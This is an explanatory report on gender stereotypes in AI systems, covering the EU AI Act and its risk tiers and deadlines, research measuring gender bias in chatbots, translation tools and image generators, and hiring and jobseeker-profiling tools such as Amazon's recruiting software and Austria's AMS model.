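# Gender stereotypes in AI systems and the EU rules meant to counter them

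## What is a gender stereotype in an AI system, and how does the EU regulate AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn from records people have made, such as web pages, photographs and past hiring decisions, and they often repeat the ideas about women and men in those records. Since 2020, European Union (EU) institutions have treated this as a problem the law should address. The EU's general law on AI, the AI Act of 2024, contains rules on bias, but the main ones apply only from December 2027.

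In April 2025 the director of the European Institute for Gender Equality (EIGE), an EU agency, asked the chatbot ChatGPT for a picture of gender equality ministers discussing AI, without saying whether the ministers were women or men. The picture showed a room mostly of men, with a few women on the sidelines as assistants, as Scheele (2025) recounted in *Algorithms and accountability*, a speech to those same ministers in Warsaw. She then asked for a picture of ministers discussing social affairs, which would have been a useful comparison, but got an error message. Scheele took the exercise as proof that stereotypes are entrenched in the platform. One picture cannot prove that, since a second attempt might have come out differently. But it is a clear example of a gender stereotype in an AI system, because the user did not specify gender and the system showed mostly men and put the women in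 junior roles.

### Stereotype, bias and harm

A gender stereotype is a generalised belief about the traits, abilities or roles of women or men, applied to a person because of their gender. One example is the belief that men decide and women assist. Gender bias is a wider term, which in an AI system means any systematic difference in how the system describes or treats people according to gender, whether or not the difference reflects a stereotype.

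EU documents have not always used "bias" this way. The Advisory Committee on Equal Opportunities for Women and Men's *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) uses the definition of gender bias in EIGE's glossary, which is prejudice that comes from seeing women as having less dignity or fewer rights than men. This definition fits a prejudiced manager but fits software badly, because a tester can compare a program's outputs but has no prejudice to look for.

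Researchers also distinguish two kinds of harm. Representational harm comes from how a system portrays a group, even if nobody loses anything by it. The committee's example was a digital assistant that answered "I'd blush if I could" when a user called it a slut. Allocative harm comes from how a system distributes goods such as jobs, loans or medical care. One example is a diagnostic tool that misses an illness in women because its developers relied on men's symptoms.

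Neither distinction determines what is legal. EU law forbids direct discrimination, which is treating a person less favourably because of sex, and indirect discrimination, which is applying a neutral-looking rule or practice that puts one sex at a particular disadvantage without justification. Scheele's picture stereotyped women, but it is probably lawful because it denied nobody a job or a service.

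Software that gives the best shifts to staff who most often accept work at short notice can disadvantage women, even though its output lists only names and hours. Employees who look after children or elderly parents will accept such work less often, and more of them are women, so an employer who cannot justify the rule may be breaking the law. The Council of the European Union's *Draft Council Conclusions on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Gender Equality* (2021) include a request that member states prevent less favourable treatment of carers when designers of work-assignment algorithms overlook care duties.

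### Models, providers and deployers

The model is the part of an AI system that learns. It is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, many billions of them in a large chatbot. A computer sets these numbers using examples called training data, which for a language model are text. It predicts the next word, compares its prediction with the real one, adjusts the numbers slightly and repeats this an enormous number of times. If "she" follows "the nurse said that" far more often than "he" does in the training data, a model that predicts well will reproduce the imbalance without anyone writing a rule that nurses are women. EIGE's *Digitalisation and equal rights* cites research from 2018 in which an older language technique linked "he" with doctor and "she" with nurse.

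Developers then usually train the model further on sample answers and people's ratings of its replies. This stage, called post-training, shapes how the model answers users, including what it does when a request doesn't specify gender. Hiring software can use a much simpler model, such as one that learns from a company's past applications which candidates got the job.

The AI Act divides responsibility mainly between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation or professional that uses the system under its own authority. OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT. If a software firm builds a CV-sorting tool on OpenAI's model and sells it under its own brand, that firm is the provider of the tool, and an employer who uses it to sort applications is the deployer.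 Somebody who generates a picture at home for fun is neither. OpenAI's model is a general-purpose AI model, which means it can do many different tasks, and the Act has separate rules for companies that supply such models.

### From White Paper to law, 2020 to 2024

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had promised AI legislation within her first 100 days in office. On 19 February 2020, the Commission instead published a consultation document, the *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The *White Paper* lists gender-based discrimination among the risks of AI in its first paragraph. It gives the example of a system trained only or mainly on data from men, which then works less well for women. The Commission acknowledged that human decisions are biased too, but worried that the same bias in an AI system could affect many more people, without the social controls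 that restrain human behaviour.

In the Commission's view, existing equality law already covered AI, but the opacity of AI systems made it hard to enforce. An applicant who cannot find out how a system reached its decision will struggle to prove that the decision was discriminatory. The Commission therefore suggested new obligations for "high-risk" applications only. An application would normally count as high-risk if both its sector and its use within that sector were risky. Software that schedules hospital appointments would not qualify, because scheduling is not a risky use even though healthcare is a risky sector. AI used in recruitment, however, would always count as high-risk, whatever the sector. One possible obligation was to use training data that adequately reflect gender and ethnicity.

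The Advisory Committee on Equal Opportunities for Women and Men, which advises the Commission, adopted its opinion a month later, on 18 March. It warned that even if developers delete every reference to sex, self-learning software works through correlations, and behaviour more common in one sex can bring the disadvantage back. A company that has employed almost only men may have no usable historical data left once developers exclude the skewed part. The committee thought that in such cases it made more sense to impose obligations on outcomes than to restrict the data. It also asked for transparency about data and for better gender statistics. It suggested research into a possible duty of human intervention whenever a decision relies on a data point that correlates significantly with sex.

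On recruitment, the committee cited an indication that around 40 percent of personnel functions in international companies already used AI. It wanted employers to disclose their selection criteria and personnel departments to learn how the tools work and how they can go wrong. It also recommended ethical guidelines and certification for the use of data in hiring.

It called for monitoring throughout a system's life, because bias can enter through the training data, the code, or new data after launch. One method it described was to send a recruitment site many CVs from women and men with the same skills and careers, and compare the interviews or wages offered. It also called for equality bodies, the national public institutions that help victims of discrimination, to have the resources and powers to investigate AI systems.

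The opinion was not binding, and much of it was tentative. For example, governments were to "assess whether" the industry should carry out gender impact assessments. In 2025 Scheele was still urging ministers to integrate such assessments into the enforcement of the AI Act.

The European Parliament set up a special committee on AI in June 2020. Chiappetta (2023), in *Navigating the AI frontier*, analysed the transcripts of two of its 30 hearings, one of them on AI and bias. The members all acknowledged that AI can be biased, and they favoured regulation. Chiappetta judged that they had a limited grasp of the technology, and some members spoke of AI as sentient.

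The European Parliament's culture committee dealt most directly with stereotypes. In its *Report on artificial intelligence in education, culture and the audiovisual sector* (19 April 2021), the committee warned that AI applications can create and replicate stereotypes through language and images. It called for a review of outputs to avoid stereotypes of every kind, technical "de-biasing" where a system needs correction, and stricter rules for AI in education. The full Parliament adopted its resolution on 19 May by 623 votes to 12, with 61 abstentions, according to its official summary, *L’intelligence artificielle dans les domaines de l’éducation, de la culture* (2021). The resolution is an own-initiative text (2020/2017(INI)), which makes it a political request with no legal force.

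The Commission proposed the AI Act between those two dates, on 21 April 2021. The proposal already listed education as high-risk, which Parliament asked for four weeks later. Despite the request for a review of outputs, the Act contains no general duty to check the text or images a system produces for stereotypes. The Star's *EU urged to ban ‘discriminatory’ AI tools that detect gender or sexuality* (2021) reported that a cross-party group of lawmakers wanted a ban on systems that label people by gender or sexuality. The final Act bans the use of biometric data, such as facial images, to infer a person's sexual orientation, but it has no equivalent ban for gender.

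National governments addressed gender stereotypes in AI in conclusions that went to employment and social affairs ministers for approval on 6 December 2021. The Council of the European Union asked member states to tackle historically biased input data in hiring algorithms and to make the criteria for assigning tasks more transparent. It suggested training on gender stereotypes for people who design AI, and asked the Commission to ensure that EU policy on AI did not perpetuate "gender-stereotypical assumptions". These too were political commitments, and most of the concrete steps were listed only as measures that action "may include".

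ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, during negotiations on the Act, and lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models that the 2021 proposal lacked. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary records Parliament's vote as 523 to 46, with 49 abstentions. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

### How the Act sorts uses by risk

The AI Act is a regulation, so it directly binds companies and authorities throughout the EU. The EU's rules against sex discrimination are mostly directives, which set results that each member state must achieve through its own legislation. A woman who believes a hiring tool rejected her because of her sex would therefore normally sue under national equality law, while the tool's provider must comply with the same AI Act across the EU.

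The two kinds of law also have different aims. The AI Act's stated purpose is to improve the internal market and promote trustworthy AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. It resembles product safety law more than equality law, and most of its duties fall on the maker before anyone is harmed, though the European Parliament's research service mentions it in an account of EU action against gender stereotypes (EPRS, 2026).

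The Act has four levels of risk. The highest level covers banned practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine of these. High-risk systems, the second level, are legal but subject to strict duties, including looking for and correcting bias. A system can be high-risk because the Act lists its use, as with CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring, or because it is a safety part of a regulated product, such as a surgical robot. Systems at the third level have only transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with a machine. The fourth level covers all other systems, which the Act leaves largely unregulated.

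Whether an AI system is high-risk depends on its use, not on the content of its output. A chatbot that draws women as assistants for a private user is not high-risk. If the same stereotype affects how a recruitment tool ranks women, the strict duties for high-risk systems apply.

Those duties are broad. Harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, explain how companies can meet them. Following a standard is voluntary, but a provider that does so is legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. The standard on bias is still a draft.

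### When the rules apply

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) dates the resulting amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, to 27 July 2026, less than a week before the deadline. The lawmakers gave their reasons in the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026): standards were late, many national authorities were not in place, and compliance was costing more than expected. The dates below come from the amendment and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, except for the start of enforcement, which comes from the Knowledge Centre Data & Society's *AI Act timeline*.

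| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | First eight bans; general provisions |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Start of enforcement; transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring |
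| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

The high-risk duties will not apply to every hiring tool from the 2027 date. Under the transitional rule in the amended Act, a high-risk system already on the market by then is subject to them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Parliament and Council specified that this rule also covers later units of the same type and model if one unit was sold in time. A CV-sorting product launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for years if its maker does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Private employers' systems have no final deadline, but sex discrimination law applies to those employers' decisions regardless of the software's age.

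## What do chatbots, translation tools and image generators say and show about women and men?

Researchers go beyond single examples like Scheele's picture of ministers by sending a system the same request many times and counting how often women and men appear, and in which roles. Several chatbots now put more women than men in stories about work, while many image generators still show a higher share of men than the workforce has. In nearly every test, though, the systems still link particular jobs and traits to one gender.

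### The UN figures

The most widely quoted numbers come from a study of 133 AI systems, in which 44 percent showed gender bias and 26 percent showed both gender and racial bias. UN Women, the United Nations agency for gender equality, cites the study in *AI is already rewriting reality for billions of people*, written for two UN meetings on AI in July 2026. UN News (2026) carried the same figures in June. The Manila Times (2026) credited the study to UN Women, but the agency only cites it, without naming its authors or explaining how they chose the systems. If they picked systems that people had already complained about, the 44 percent figure can't be applied to AI systems in general.

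UN Women also writes that when researchers asked language models to complete sentences beginning with a person's gender, about 20 percent of the responses were sexist or misogynistic. Some described women as sex objects or as their husbands' property. Global Government Forum's *UN Women urges governments and developers to embed gender equality into AI* attributes the figure to UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency. UNDP's *AI, gender bias and development* dates UNESCO's study to 2024 and adds that the models linked women with words like "home" and "family". UN Women cites no repeat of the study on newer models, so the 20 percent figure does not establish the rate for chatbots in 2026.

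### Stereotypes in 30 European languages

Counting sexist sentences misses stereotypes that don't appear outright in a model's output. *EuroGEST* (Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues, 2025) looks for these in the probabilities that language models assign to words. A tester gives a model two versions of a sentence that differ only in gender and compares the probabilities of their words. In Slovak, a man says *Som emotívny* ("I am emotional") and a woman says *Som emotívna*. English doesn't mark the speaker's gender, so the English test adds "he said" or "she said" after the sentence.

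The researchers started from 3,565 English sentences, each tied to one of 16 stereotypes that an earlier team had chosen with the help of gender experts. They ran the sentences through Google Translate into 29 other languages and discarded the poor translations, which left about 71,000 sentences. Professional translators checked 100 sentences per language. They rated the quality at 90.8 out of 100 on average and agreed with the gender labels 95.9 percent of the time, with the weakest results for Maltese.

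Each sentence gets a score:

*r* = *P*(masculine) / (*P*(masculine) + *P*(feminine))

*P* is the average probability per word, or piece of a word, in that version of the sentence. A score of 0.5 means that both versions are equally probable. But masculine forms are more common in training text, so a model can score above 0.5 on almost every sentence without stereotyping. Rowe and colleagues therefore divided the average score for sentences about male stereotypes by the average for sentences about female ones. A ratio above 1 indicates stereotyping. For example, a model that scored 0.66 on the first group and 0.60 on the second would have a ratio of 1.1.

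The researchers tested 24 models from six families. The strongest stereotypes were that women are beautiful, empathetic and neat, and that men are leaders, strong, tough and professional. Thirteen of the 16 stereotypes appeared consistently. The exceptions were that women are weak, that men are providers and that men are sexual. The models tended to associate sentences about being sexual with women, which the researchers attributed to writers sexualising women. In Czech, the models also tended to associate sentences about being childish with women, although the stereotype tested was that men are childish. In Slovenian, sentences about being weak did follow the stereotype that women are weak.

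Most of the stereotypes grew stronger with model size in Qwen 2.5, a Chinese model family tested at five sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The other families showed the same trend. A possible explanation is that stereotypes are patterns in the training text, and larger models capture patterns better. Instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, did not reliably reduce stereotyping, and some tuned models stereotyped more than their untuned versions.

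These results are good evidence of what the models have absorbed but weaker evidence of what users see, because a slightly higher probability may never change a reply. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that such tests can't predict discrimination in a particular use. Even the largest model they tested was small compared with those behind commercial chatbots.

### Who is "she" in an Italian office?

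The Italian study, *An Empirical Investigation of Gender Stereotype Representation in Large Language Models* (Giachino, Rondina and colleagues, 2025), tested models' actual replies. It used three pairs of Italian job titles that are the same for women and men, each with a senior and a junior role. In one prompt, the researchers wrote that the manager and the assistant had talked on the phone because she was late for the morning shift, and then asked who was late, although "she" could be either of them.

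The researchers wrote five such prompts, varied the pronoun and the order of the jobs, and sent each version 30 times to two models, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and Google's gemini-1.5-flash. Fewer than 2 percent of the 3,600 answers were too vague to count. The table shows how often the answer was the senior person.

| Job pair | Gemini, "he" | Gemini, "she" | ChatGPT, "he" | ChatGPT, "she" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
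| Manager or assistant | 69% | 0% | 94% | 3% |
| Principal or teacher | 36% | 0% | 32% | 7% |
| Chef or sous-chef | 54% | 7% | 62% | 11% |

Gemini's answers made "he" the teacher more often than the principal, so the model did not simply give men the senior role. But none of its 293 answers about "she" made her the principal. This difference between "he" and "she" matters more here than how often "he" was the principal.

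The design probably made the results starker than they would be in ordinary use. The researchers ended every prompt with a request for a short answer to discourage evasive replies, but this left the models little room to reply that the sentence was ambiguous. The study also used only 20 different prompts per job pair, and both models date from 2024.

### Stories with more women, or with none

In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to write the opening of a story about a person with a given job, without specifying the person's gender. They repeated this 75 times for each of 106 jobs and inferred the character's gender from the name. Most of the models wrote about women in at least 65 percent of the stories, and even the lawyers were mostly women. At least 80 percent of the characters were women in 35 jobs,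 while men had a similar majority in only five.

GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, had male main characters in 82 percent of its stories. It predates the heavy post-training that companies now use, and the researchers suspect that this training caused the reversal. That is plausible, but GPT-2 XL differs from GPT-4o in many other ways.

The researchers ranked the jobs from most female to most male for each model. All ten rankings were still closer to people's stereotypes, as recorded in a 2003 survey, than to US employment figures. The difference was slight for GPT-4o, whose rank correlation was 0.57 with the stereotypes and 0.54 with the employment figures (1 means an identical order). It was larger for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, at 0.74 and 0.66.

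Other AI-generated stories are nearly balanced by gender. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) found a difference of only about 2 percent between female and male characters across occupations, and larger imbalances in ethnicity.

Stories about talking animals gave a very different result. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) had six models continue a story in which a bear, a pig or another animal says it must go somewhere, such as the river. The models included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from late 2025. Of 23,800 stories, 57.2 percent gave the animal no gender, using "it" or repeating a noun such as "the pig". Another 40.6 percent made it male and 2.2 percent made it female. GPT-5.1 made the animal male most often, in 65.2 percent of its stories, compared with 40.2 percent for the older GPT-4o. Claude made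 it female most often, in 3.8 percent.

Finkley and colleagues compared this with the responses of 1,327 people who had completed almost the same sentence. People made 39.8 percent of the animals male and 13.4 percent female, so the researchers concluded that the models were six times less likely to write a female character. That slightly overstates the difference, because people saw only the river version. In the models' river stories, 31.6 percent of the animals were male and 2.8 percent were female, about a fifth of the human share. The models gave animals a gender less often than people did, and the drop was much larger for female characters.

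In UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), Walsh's explanation is that companies use neutral wording to avoid bias where gender is unclear. She says this is a hypothesis, since outsiders can't see how most of these companies train their models. If she is right, a safeguard against stereotypes has produced another representational harm.

### Less open sexism, persistent associations

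The leading chatbots rarely endorse sexist statements. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises experiments by Bai and colleagues in which models largely refused to agree with stereotypical statements, and GPT-4 showed little or no bias on standard tests. But the models showed implicit bias, meaning that they linked groups with stereotyped words or roles without stating an opinion about them. This bias was strongest for race, followed by gender. Larger models tended to show more of it than smaller ones, as in the European test.

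The gap between explicit and implicit bias may be closing in the newest commercial models. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) compares questions that name a social group with questions that only hint at it through typical characteristics. When the text left the answer open, all eight open-weight models, which anyone can download, gave more biased answers to the questions that only hinted at the group. Three closed commercial models scored almost the same on both kinds of question. These results combine several kinds of social group, so they don't establish that the gap has closed for gender.

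A language model's guess about a person's gender can depend on things that the text mentions but does not connect with that person. Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, gave nine models sentences such as "Someone walked past a flower shop" and asked for the person's likely gender. Although walking past a shop is no clue to gender, places, activities and other things that people associate with women raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2 percent to 34.8 percent. Averaged over all 124 cues, including male ones, a cue that was only nearby had 73 percent of the effect of one the person engaged with, for example by shopping there. Eight of the models were small open ones and the ninth was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and real conversations contain far more context than one short sentence. But a bias test that only varies facts about the person would miss this effect.

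*A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) found stronger gender stereotypes in humans than in Mistral, Llama 3 and Claude Haiku.

### Translation

Finnish uses one pronoun, *hän*, for both "he" and "she", so *Hän on lääkäri* means that somebody is a doctor without specifying their gender. An English translation normally needs "He is a doctor" or "She is a doctor", either of which adds information that the original lacks. The same problem arises when translating from English into a language that marks gender on adjectives or nouns, as with the two Slovak versions of "I am emotional". If a translation tool gives only one gendered version, the gender is a guess. It could instead show both versions or, in English, use "they".

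When the source text doesn't state a person's gender, neither a masculine nor a feminine translation is strictly an error, so researchers measure how often a tool uses each. In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026), Llama 2 and the translation model TowerBase used masculine forms about 85 percent of the time. TowerInstruct, which is instruction-tuned, used feminine forms in about 25 percent of cases, so tuning reduced the masculine default here but did not remove it. Both language models tested in *ConGA* (2026) also translated people of unstated gender as men far more often than as women.

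Suppose half the people in a set of documents are women and a tool writes the masculine 85 percent of the time, regardless of the person's gender. It will get the gender wrong for half the people overall, as a coin toss would, but for 85 percent of the women and only 15 percent of the men.

Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the 85 percent may not apply to current translation apps. Rowe and colleagues found a different assumption in Google Translate's output when they used it to prepare their test sentences. In some languages, changing the speaker of a sentence about romance from a man to a woman also changed the partner's gender, as though every couple were heterosexual.

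### Images

*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, July 2025) is the broadest comparison of commercial image generators. It tested 13 of them, including OpenAI's GPT Image 1 and Google's Imagen 4, with the same 75 requests for a person at work, none of which mentioned gender. A third of the requests concerned jobs that mostly men do, a third jobs that mostly women do, and the rest were mixed. The table compares the 965 resulting images with US labour statistics.

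| Type of job | Men in the workforce | Men in the images |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly men | 81.1% | 93.0% |
| Mixed | 49.8% | 68.3% |
| Mostly women | 17.0% | 22.5% |

Contreras concludes that the generators amplify stereotypes, but the figures support this for men's jobs and not for women's. Contreras writes that the images of women's jobs show a smaller share of men than the workforce, but the averages in the table show a slightly larger share, and the difference was not statistically significant.

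A generator's overall average can be misleading. Gen-4, from the company Runway, showed men in 46.7 percent of its images overall, but in 96 percent of the images of men's jobs and 4 percent of the images of women's jobs, the widest gap of any generator tested. The corresponding figures for Amazon's Nova Canvas, which had the narrowest gap, were 64 and 37.5 percent. The samples were small, at about 25 images per category. Contreras also works for the firm that makes the testing tool and used language models to collect the labour statistics. But a human check of 140 images agreed with the automatic gender labels in 135 cases.

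Open-source generators did worse. For *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) made 8,000 images of 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image model. On average, women make up about half of the US workforce in these occupations, but 76.4 percent of the people in the images were men. Even in the images of the ten occupations that have historically had female majorities, 57.6 percent were men. Women are 82 percent of American social workers but were 22 percent of those in the Stable Diffusion 2.1 images. They are 48 percent of scientists but appeared in only 1 to 18 percent of the images of scientists, depending on the version.

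The share of men rose from 77.0 percent in the oldest version of Stable Diffusion to 77.3 and then 81.0 percent, before falling to 70.1 percent in the newest, SD 3 Medium. Gupta and Brown also made 100 images of the five most stereotyped occupations with OpenAI's GPT-image-1. Men appeared in 68.5 percent of them, compared with 84.5 percent for Stable Diffusion. This suggests an improvement, but the sample is tiny and the images were all made with one phrasing.

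Developers evidently have some control over how their systems portray women and men. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) compared AI-generated images with Finnish labour statistics. For gender-balanced occupations, the generator Ideogram showed women in 48.4 percent of images, while OpenAI's older DALL·E 3 showed them in 3.2 percent. Contreras thinks the more balanced services probably rewrite users' requests or filter the images. Many such images reach the public unchecked. According to UN Women, only 51 percent of marketers have a person test AI-generated material before release.

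### Voice assistants

Voice assistants drew this kind of criticism before chatbots became popular. The "I'd blush if I could" reply that the Advisory Committee cited came from Apple's assistant Siri, and UNESCO made it the title of a 2019 report, as Arab News recounts. Siri had a female voice, and Apple had programmed the reply. Most of the other cases involve learned associations, which are spread across billions of numbers and are far harder to remove than a scripted line.

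In 2021 Apple stopped giving Siri a female voice by default in English and began asking users to choose a voice. But choosing a voice doesn't change the stereotypes users bring with them. In *AI Gender Bias*, Bhutia describes a study in which people rewarded male-presenting AI assistants more than female-presenting ones in a workplace setting.

### Is it a stereotype if the statistics are true?

The campaign group C-Fam replied to UN Women that language models learn from human writing and are "arguably only reflecting reality". It accused UN Women of wanting to rewrite that reality. Most nurses are women, so a picture of a female nurse is hardly a distortion.

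But a system can match a real gap, exaggerate it or invent one, and Contreras's averages include all three. In women's jobs, the generators roughly matched the workforce. In men's jobs, they exaggerated a real male majority of 81 percent to 93 percent, and in mixed jobs they invented a male majority. C-Fam's argument applies only where the images match the workforce. It applies even less to Stable Diffusion's images of social workers, which turned a large female majority into a male one.

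Human writing is not the same as reality, since people also write down their prejudices. The job stories in the study by Chen, Zhan and colleagues matched people's stereotypes more closely than they matched the employment figures, and there are no employment figures for a story about a talking bear to reflect.

The objection is stronger when a system has to give a single answer. Suppose that 30 percent of managers and 80 percent of assistants are women, and that both are equally likely to be late. If "she" was late, the chance that she is the manager is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.80), or about 27 percent. The best guess is the assistant, and a model that always makes this guess will be right 73 percent of the time. But it will never name a woman as the manager, as in Gemini's Italian answers. Guesses that are reasonable one by one can together give a false picture of who does which job. The Italian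 study has no employment figures to test the guesses against, but the accurate answer to its questions was in any case that one can't tell from the sentence.

Matching images to the workforce also requires someone to choose which workforce figures to use. Gupta and Brown point out that about 29 percent of American janitors and building cleaners are women, compared with 89 percent of maids and housekeeping cleaners, so the right share for a picture of "a cleaner" depends on which job the word refers to. Nova Canvas, the least stereotyped generator in Contreras's test, showed many more women in male-dominated jobs than work in them. Such images could suit a careers brochure but misrepresent the workforce in a documentary.

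### Do the outputs change what people believe?

There is much less evidence on how this output affects people. The tests of text, translation and images measured what systems produce and did not follow the people who read or see it. Finkley and colleagues argue that animal stories shape children's early ideas about gender, but leave the effect of AI-written stories on readers to future research.

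OECD's *AI Language Models Reinforce Gender Stereotypes and Inequality Among Young Women* (2026), an entry in the organisation's database of AI incidents, makes a stronger claim. It reports that the consultancy LLYC found ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Mistral and Llama labelling young women as "fragile" and steering them towards traditional roles, and that this harmed the self-perception of women aged 16 to 25 in 12 countries. The entry's summary is AI-generated. Chatbot answers alone can't show that anyone's self-perception changed. To show that, researchers would have to compare young women who had received such answers with similar women who had not.

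## Do AI systems treat women and men differently in hiring, pay and care?

When an AI system scores job applicants, suggests a salary or summarises somebody's care needs, gender stereotypes can cause allocative harm, meaning that someone loses out on a job, pay or care. The evidence is mixed. Amazon's early hiring tool marked women down, while most newer language models slightly favour women when they assess CVs that differ only in gender. Some models have treated women worse in tests on pay and on care records.

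### Two systems that deducted points

In 2014, Amazon started work on software that would give job applicants between one and five stars. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) is based on accounts from five people familiar with the project. The developers trained the software on ten years of CVs sent to the company, most of them from men. It learned to mark down graduates of two women's colleges and CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". It also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon made the software neutral towards particular terms, but this did not guarantee that it wouldn't discriminate in other ways, and the company had disbanded the team by early 2017. The software also recommended unqualified people almost at random. Amazon said its recruiters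 never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. The case is good evidence of how a hiring model can pick up bias, but it does not show that any particular woman lost a job because of it.

The Austrian public employment service, AMS, announced in October 2018 that it would compute jobseekers' chances of finding work. Allhutter and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, analysed the published documents. AMS would put people in group A if they had more than a 66 percent chance of at least three months' work in the next seven months, and in group C if they had less than a 25 percent chance of six months' work in the next two years. Everyone else would be in group B, where AMS planned to concentrate its spending. The example model in the documents deducted 0.14 points for being female. It also deducted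 points for care duties, but only from women, because AMS had found that such duties hardly affected men's prospects. AMS argued that the scores captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market.

A deduction did not always mean less help, however. The model converts the sum of a person's points into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−sum))

A man whose points give him a 67 percent chance is in group A and gets little support. A woman with the same record has 0.14 points fewer, so her chance is about 64 percent and she is in group B, which gets more support. But a woman near the lower threshold could drop into group C and lose support. Lopez (2021) pointed out in *Bias does not equal bias* that people with several deductions were at risk of this, such as a woman over 50 with care duties and no EU citizenship.

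Johannes Kopf of the AMS board replied to critics that women were underrepresented in group C and that AMS had committed half of its resources to supporting women (Kayser-Bril, 2019, *Austria’s employment agency rolls out discriminatory algorithm, sees no problem*). Kayser-Bril also reported that AMS had released only two of its 96 models. That made Kopf's claim about group C hard for outsiders to check.

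A later test on real jobseekers found the opposite problem for women, with a model that overstated their advantage over men in finding work. Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, rebuilt the AMS model for young adults and applied it to data on people under 25 who had registered as unemployed in Vienna in 2014. In this model, being female added points, while care duties deducted about five times as many. Women were 9 percentage points more likely than men to find work, but 19 points more likely to be put in group A. Among people who did not find work, women were also 19 points more likely than men to be in group A, and so to miss out on help they needed. The exact sizes of these differences are uncertain because the researchers calculated them on the 30 percent of the 678-person dataset they had set aside for testing.

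Advisers would have had to use the system from 1 January 2021, according to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), Austria's highest administrative court. The data protection authority banned it in August 2020, and the final court ruling on the ban came five years later, on 1 September 2025. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reported that the Public Employment Service (AMS) had already had to delete the data and that the project is over. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) nevertheless describes the ruling as support for the tool's continued use.

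### How a name-swap test works

Amazon's tool and the Austrian model learned from records of past applicants or jobseekers. An employer can now paste a CV into a general-purpose language model and ask for an assessment, without training a model first. Researchers test such models by giving them pairs of made-up applications that differ only in the name, a method economists first used on human employers.

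In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran a large test of this kind. They started with about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States. For each one they wrote several candidate profiles, with schools, grades and past jobs, and used each profile twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's. The two names in each of the resulting 48,048 pairs signalled the same race, so race could not explain a difference in the answers.

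They then told a language model to act as an HR manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone interview. They gave the model one candidate at a time, without mentioning that there was a second version. The researchers set the model to always choose its most probable answer, which removes most of the random variation between runs.

The gender gap is the percentage of men who got a "yes" minus the percentage of women who did. Pairs in which both got the same answer don't affect the gap. With GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, only the man got a "yes" in 1,750 of the 48,048 pairs, and only the woman did in 827. The gap is therefore (1,750 − 827) / 48,048, or 1.92 percentage points in favour of men.

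To check whether chance could explain such a gap, Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test, where *b* and *c* are the two counts:

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

If the model treated the names alike, the test statistic would exceed 3.84 only about one time in 20. For GPT-3.5 it was about 330, so chance is very unlikely to explain the preference for men. But the preference was small, since the man and the woman got the same answer in almost 95 percent of the pairs.

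### Most recent models slightly favour women

Ten of the 13 models in the gender test favoured women, by between 0.18 and 5.80 percentage points. Only GPT-3.5 favoured men, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini, which OpenAI released in March 2026, showed no gap. Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, had the largest gap, at 5.80 points. If 1,000 women and 1,000 men applied with the same CVs, 58 more women than men would get an interview. The next largest gap was 2.12 points, for DeepSeek-V3.1.

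Gao and colleagues suggest that companies' post-training first shifted the models from favouring men to favouring women, and has since brought some of them closer to neutral. This fits the results for job stories, in which newer models wrote mostly about women and GPT-2 XL mostly about men. Models that favoured women also tended to favour names associated with Black Americans, as one would expect if the same kind of training caused both. But this comparison includes only one early model, so the test can't establish that models in general favoured men until 2023.

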